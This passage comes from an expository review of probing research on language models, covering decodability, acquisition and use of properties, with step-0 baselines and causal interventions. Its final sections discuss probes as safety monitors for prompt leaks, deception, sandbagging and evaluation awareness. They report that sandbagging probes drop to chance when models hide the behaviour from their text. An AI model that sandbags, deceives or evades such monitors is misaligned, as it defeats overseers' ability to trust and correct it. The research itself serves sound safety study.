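Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a similar gap on a very different task. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. At step 0, a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt scored 37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels, so the untrained model's hidden states already carried some of the signal. After 8.4 billion tokens of pre-training, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's answers were still at chance (11.1%). The final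 base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, accuracy fell to 37.7%, so the point in training at which a model seems able to answer can depend heavily on the test.

### What an answer at chance can hide

Finding that a probe does better than the model's answers does not show that the output scores lack the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple counterexample. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1, equally often, and let the model's scores for the two answers be

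$$S = (0,\; Z - 2).$$

The second score is either $-2$ or $-1$, so the model always chooses the first answer and is right half the time, even though the second score is enough to determine the label exactly.

Something similar could have happened in Pythia at step 512. If the model always scored "is" above "are", but by a smaller margin after plural subjects, its accuracy would be 50% even though its scores differed between singular and plural subjects. A classifier that learned its own threshold for the margin would detect that difference.

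Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a related test on Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt listed six pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting text, and the model had to recall the task for one name. At the end of pre-training, the researchers trained one linear classifier on the last hidden state and another on the output scores of the 25 possible answers. On the 193 test questions the model got wrong, the difference in log loss between the classifiers was only 0.007, with a 95% interval from $-0.179$ to 0.162. The hidden state therefore had no detectable advantage over the output scores, though the test was too small to rule one out.

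The same study probed a middle layer of Pythia models of several sizes throughout pre-training. Accuracy rose to between 65% and 71% in the models with at least a billion parameters. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it stayed close to 17%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the six tasks in the prompt.

### Changing only the output layer's learning rate

*Learning to Read Out* tests whether how fast the output layer learns affects the gap between availability and expression. It trained three models with 31 million parameters each from the same initial weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. The models differed only in the output layer's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, normal, or four times normal.

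These models were too small for the agreement tests, so the researchers used an easier property, the next token's frequency class (one of four). At steps 256 and 512, the probe's lead over the model's own predictions was largest with the slow output layer and smallest with the fast one. The lead had disappeared by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates and by step 2,048 at the slow rate.

After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fast output layer had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's, but all the losses ended within 0.06 nats of each other. A change in training that hardly affected the final loss therefore changed when information appeared in the answers. The researchers ran each condition only once. The output layer also contains about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

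The hidden states themselves probably had to change before an output layer could use the agreement information, so slow learning in the output layer does not fully explain the agreement results. The researchers also combined hidden states from one checkpoint with output layers from others. With hidden states from step 512, even the best output layer from the other intermediate checkpoints chose the right verb only about half the time.

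### High scores at step 0

The number-comparison tasks in *Learning to Read Out* show that a final probe score can be misleading. A typical prompt is "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" Probes scored 99 to 100% on three versions of the task for the final Pythia-6.9B, but the same probes scored 86 to 89% at step 0, before training. The final scores alone therefore don't show that the model learned to compare numbers.

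A probe can reach such a score by learning a value for each number. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of numbers between 2 and 99, so each number occurred in about 20 pairs, giving the probe many chances to learn its value. Pre-training raised the scores by 10 to 14 points, but perhaps only by giving numbers of similar size similar embeddings. A better test of comparison would exclude some numbers entirely from the probe's training data. The model's own answers provide little support for the claim either, since the final model chose correctly in only 45 to 63% of cases.

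A step-0 score is necessary even when the experiment controls for the words in the prompt. In another task, the prompt is "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", and the probe classifies whether the recipient is the first or second person named. The researchers paired each prompt with one that contains the same words in a different order, so the words alone do not determine the answer. The probe still scored 92% at step 0, because the untrained network preserves information about word order.

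### When different properties appear

When a curve rises can also depend on the probing data. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B. One probe distinguished morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Another used pairs in which the moral judgement depends on the context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. The table shows when each probe's accuracy, averaged across layers, first reached 70%, and the accuracy of a classifier that used only the words, without a language model.

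| Property | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral judgement in context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammatical word order and agreement | 6,000 | 59% |

Properties that were easier to identify from individual words became decodable earlier. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this order therefore doesn't establish that the model learned simple moral vocabulary first and moral judgement in context later. It may largely reflect how difficult each dataset is.

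A transfer test gives stronger evidence about judgement in context. The researcher divided the sentence pairs into four types, which varied the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Probes trained on three types and tested on the fourth scored 55% at step 0 and about 82% by step 9,000. In the fully trained model they reached 85%, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier. The probes must have learned something that carries over between types, but this could still be partly the tone of words such as "humiliate" and "hurt". The word-based classifier treats such words as unrelated, while trained embeddings may capture their similarity. A probe on the averaged embeddings from the same checkpoint would be a fairer comparison.

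### What a flat accuracy curve can hide

Once accuracy is close to its maximum, it cannot show further improvement. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' BERT models, F1 for part of speech levelled off around step 10,000, but the description length of the labels kept falling, which means the tags were still becoming easier for a probe to learn. Description length also improved more clearly than F1 for coreference and natural language inference.

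Averaging over labels can also hide changes. Among named entities, F1 for people and organisations kept rising after scores for most other classes had levelled off, probably because the model was encountering more names.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured the angle between the subspaces that probes used at successive checkpoints. It was about 45° during the phase of rapid learning and still 5 to 20° at the end of pre-training. This movement is weaker evidence of further learning, because a rotation of all the hidden states would also turn the subspace without making the property easier to decode.

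Reblitz-Richardson proposed robustness to noise as another measure. The method adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the hidden states and finds the smallest noise level $\sigma$ at which the trained probe's accuracy $A$ drops below 60%:

$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : A(h + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

For morally loaded words, accuracy was 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. Over the same period, the average $\sigma^*$ fell from 18.3 to 4.7, so the representation seemed to be growing more fragile long after accuracy had levelled off.

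Most of this change came from the scale of the hidden states. If all their values shrink, the same amount of noise does more damage, even if the two classes are equally well separated relative to that scale. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's hidden states to a standard size, the average $\sigma^*$ rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. The pre-training curves are therefore poor evidence that robustness to noise reveals learning that accuracy doesn't show.

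A fine-tuning experiment supports the measure better. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 74 to 75% for all three. After correction for scale, $\sigma^*$ was 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The effect was small, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91 for the difference between the fables and the statements, but it suggests that models can differ in how well they separate the classes even when probes are equally accurate.

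### Linking decodability to the training data

A rising curve shows that pre-training changed the score, but not which texts caused the change or how the model computes the property. To test the influence of the data, Liu and colleagues pre-trained separate RoBERTa models on about 12 gigabytes each of Wikipedia, news and stories. Linguistic knowledge developed before the other kinds of knowledge in all three models. Factual knowledge depended most on the source and developed very slowly in the model trained on stories. The amount of text mattered less, since increasing the Wikipedia data from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference to the final scores.

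Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a more specific cause. They studied factual relations such as musicians and their instruments in GPT-J and two OLMo models. For "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the hidden state of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ the last hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They tested whether a single linear map approximates this step for the whole relation:

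$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

The map differs from an ordinary probe because $W$ and $b$ come from the model's own computation on eight examples rather than from a classifier trained on labels. To score the map, the researchers used it to edit the hidden state of one subject and checked whether the model's prediction switched to another subject's answer, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar".

They then counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the OLMo training data up to each of eight checkpoints. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.82 with the map's score. The average score exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together about 2,000 times in OLMo-7B's data and 4,400 times in OLMo-1B's. For GPT-J, where only counts for the whole training set were available, the threshold was about 1,100.

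Relations that passed the threshold early already had good linear maps at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. Relations at the same checkpoint differed according to how often their facts had appeared, so the amount of training alone cannot explain the pattern. However, there is no score for step 0, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to represent linearly.

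A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. With examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, although the map scored only 44% and each star had appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. To test whether frequency itself produces the linear maps, researchers would have to pre-train models on texts that differ only in how often selected facts occur.

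## Whether the model uses what the probe decodes

Even if a property is decodable because of pre-training, the model may not use it. The third claim, that the model uses the property, means that its later computation depends on the information, so changing the information in the hidden states would change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe decodes.

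Two results from *Learning to Read Out*, both described earlier, show that decodability, acquisition and use are separate. Probes could decode which of two people receives a ring even from an untrained model, which had not acquired that information. By step 512 of pre-training, Pythia had acquired the grammatical number of the subject but did not yet use it to choose between "is" and "are", though it may have used it for other predictions.

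### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their training task requires. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, using a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs. For one training set, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this set, so it could not help an encoder tell whether one sentence implied the other. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular. For comparison, they trained encoders on equally large samples of the full dataset, where the property did vary.

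They then probed all the encoders with sentences in which the property varied. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors: varied / constant in training | Word vectors trained from scratch: varied / constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
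| Number of subject | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Number of object | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

Whether the property could help with the task made almost no difference to the probes' scores. The word vectors mattered much more: training them from scratch lowered the scores by about 10 to 20 points. The probes were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 200 units, but they could not succeed by memorising words, because the words that carried the property differed between the training and test sets.

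In the set with singular subjects, other nouns could still be plural, so an encoder might have benefited from representing number in general. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial task without this problem. The encoder received two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a "c". Its accuracy was lower for encoders with fewer hidden units, although these did the task equally well. Networks may therefore retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

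### Removing a property and measuring the effect

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's hidden states. They trained a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the property, then subtracted the part of each hidden state that the classifier relied on:

$$h' = h - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}Wh.$$

The symbol $^{+}$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which also works when the rows of $W$ are linearly dependent. After this step $Wh' = 0$, so the classifier can no longer tell words apart. The researchers trained a new classifier on the altered states and repeated the procedure until no classifier did more than one point better than always choosing the most frequent label. They then passed the final hidden states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

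Removing anything from a hidden state can do damage, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. They ran the experiment both with the target word visible in the input and with it masked, as in BERT's training. With nothing removed, BERT correctly predicted about 94% of visible words and 57 to 58% of masked ones. The table gives percentages, and its probe accuracies are for visible words.

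| Property | Probe accuracy | Visible words: random / property removed | Masked words: random / property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 89.7 / 61.9 | 54.6 / 33.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 92.6 / 83.1 | 56.9 / 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 57.5 / 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 93.9 / 94.3 | 57.3 / 56.2 |
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 12.3 / 7.1 | 4.7 / 4.7 |

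Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that its output layer uses this information or something closely correlated with it. The effect was largest for grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them slightly improved the prediction of visible words. Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy does not show that a model uses a property. When words were masked, however, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to some extent when it has to infer a word from its context.

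The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions for visible words, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage.

To check that the damage came from the intended property, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output layer. For part of speech, accuracy on masked words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. This check is fairly weak because the correct tag is a strong hint about the masked word that BERT did not have before, and it could make up for other damage.

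### Why an intervention can miss real use

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) explains how redundancy can hide a model's use of the information a probe decodes. Suppose a hidden state contains two copies of the same information, $h = (z, z)$. The later layers use the first copy, but the probe learns from the second. An intervention guided by the probe changes only the second copy, so the output stays the same even though the model uses the information.

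They found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They estimated how much information each half of a hidden state contained about a word's depth in the sentence's syntactic tree. The halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats, but together they contained only 2.7, so most of the information in each half was also in the other.

Their solution was to hide random parts of the hidden state while training the probe, so that it learned to draw on every copy of the information. Using these probes to change BERT's hidden states affected its predictions in some cases where standard probes had shown little or no effect. They also found evidence, which earlier work had not, that a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions used syntax.

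Elazar and colleagues' procedure removes every copy of a property that a linear classifier can find in a layer, but later layers may reconstruct it. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the general problem overdetermination. When several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour on their own, disabling one may have no visible effect.

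The removal can also be incomplete. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, changed BERT's representation of whether a subject was singular or plural and checked the result with separately trained probes. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the intervention fully achieved its goal, Elazar and colleagues' procedure scored 0.33 in the last layer. A related method, which uses the same kind of classifiers to swap singular and plural instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 and reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb form from 98.6% to almost zero.

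Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing number is ill-defined, because every English subject is either singular or plural and no real sentence matches the erased state. Reversing the number does match a real sentence, such as one with "boys" in place of "boy". Both methods also altered the representation of another noun's number, so even a large effect may not come entirely from the intended property.

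### What interventions add to the question of origin

If removing a property harms a trained model's predictions more than removing random directions does, the later layers probably learned to depend on that property during pre-training, because an untrained model predicts words at chance and has no accuracy to lose. The information itself may still have been available without training. For example, a model can learn to use a word's position even though a probe can decode position from a model with random weights.

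Elazar and colleagues did not apply their method to an untrained BERT, so their results do not show how much of the trained model's part-of-speech information came from pre-training. The same limit applies to the neuron ablations by Griffiths and Musolesi, which test whether a model relies on certain neurons. A lack of effect is also not evidence that a model failed to acquire the information, since a model can acquire information before it uses it, as Pythia apparently did with grammatical number.

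Causal methods can also give misleading results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which such methods produced plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing. A researcher therefore needs both an untrained baseline and an intervention with its own controls to show that a model learned a property and uses it.

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, its weights may be a poor guide to what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer, as measured by gradients.

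They then removed small sets of features and counted how often the answer changed. On average across five samples of the data, removing features on both lists changed 10.5% of answers, removing equally many features aligned only with the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance in 32 models

If models rely on the syntax that probes decode, models with better probe scores might also be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. It trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and scored each probe by how many of the links between words in a sentence's syntactic tree it recovered.

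They measured grammatical performance with 67,000 minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

None of the three probe scores significantly predicted overall accuracy on these pairs. The best explained about 5% of the variance between models, after adjustment for the number of predictors, and the worst explained none. When the researchers analysed 13 grammatical phenomena separately, only agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to showed a significant relationship, and only for two of the probes. They treat this result with caution because a control probe trained on similarity in word meaning also predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

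They then checked whether the probe found the link that mattered for the choice, such as the one between a subject and its verb, in individual sentences from four difficult test sets. On three of the sets, the probe's success matched the model's in only about 40 to 60% of cases for most models.

This is strong evidence against using syntax probes to rank models by grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence about whether models use the syntax that probes decode, because the researchers did not intervene on the hidden states. If all 32 models represent syntax well enough for most of the pairs, the remaining differences in performance may have other causes. A model could also rely on a link between a subject and its verb without representing the whole tree in the form these probes are designed to detect. The geometric-constraint study found a similar mismatch between what probes decoded and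 the models' answers.

### Probes as detectors

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the model acquired or uses the information a probe decodes. A probe that monitors a model for harmful behaviour mainly has to work on new data. *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) used linear probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would reveal its confidential instructions. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 even on new instructions and new attacks.

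AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

Suppose two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful response has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1 and random scores give 0.5.

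AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. If most conversations are harmless, false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false alarm rate is low. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* therefore allowed false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary chats and measured how many deceptive responses the probes still caught.

There is a strong case that decodability is enough here. A monitor that catches leaks on new data is just as useful if random weights could have supplied its features, or if the model does not use the direction that the probe reads. Decodability is also easier to establish, because a developer can test it on held-out data, whereas evidence of acquisition depends on the choice of baseline and evidence of use depends on interventions with side effects. Decodability is also what matters for privacy, because if someone can recover a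 user's age or health from stored hidden states, those states disclose it, whatever the reason. Even Ravichander and colleagues, who criticise other uses of probes, recommend them for finding out what information is available in sentence vectors for later applications, "irrespective of how that encoding came to be".

But the new data must include the cases the monitor is meant to catch. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at ICML 2026, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals the behaviour, for example when the instructions request it or the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Removing this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

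The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 (practically chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluations.

How much these results matter depends on what the probe is for. If the text in deployment will contain the same evidence, 0.89 may be a fair estimate of the sandbagging probe's performance, although a classifier that reads only the text might do as well. If the probe is meant to catch sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text, it is close to useless. A developer can check this by testing the probe on such cases, without determining where the information came from.

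*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes depended on those words. But an AUROC this far below 0.5 also means that the probes ranked harmless requests above malicious ones almost every time, so the hidden states still separated the two groups, though in the opposite direction.

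### Claims about what a model knows or represents

The 0.89 score for sandbagging would be poor evidence that a model represents its own intention to underperform. A probe could reach that score by detecting an instruction to underperform, much as a probe on an untrained network can detect particular words. A claim about what the model has learned to represent requires a higher score than a probe gets on an untrained network, and tests in which the wording does not give away the answer.

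Research on "evaluation awareness", the idea that models represent whether someone is testing them, has had this problem. Earlier studies supported the idea with probes that distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format and context separately, and found that the probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts. A developer who only wants to recognise benchmark-style prompts could still use such a probe, but its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

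Some applications also need evidence that the model uses the information a probe decodes. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* distinguishes between using a probe's direction to detect a behaviour, using it to steer the model away from the behaviour, and removing it to suppress the behaviour. Steering and suppression work only if changing the hidden states along that direction changes what the model does, so a developer has to test them with interventions even when the probe is accurate.
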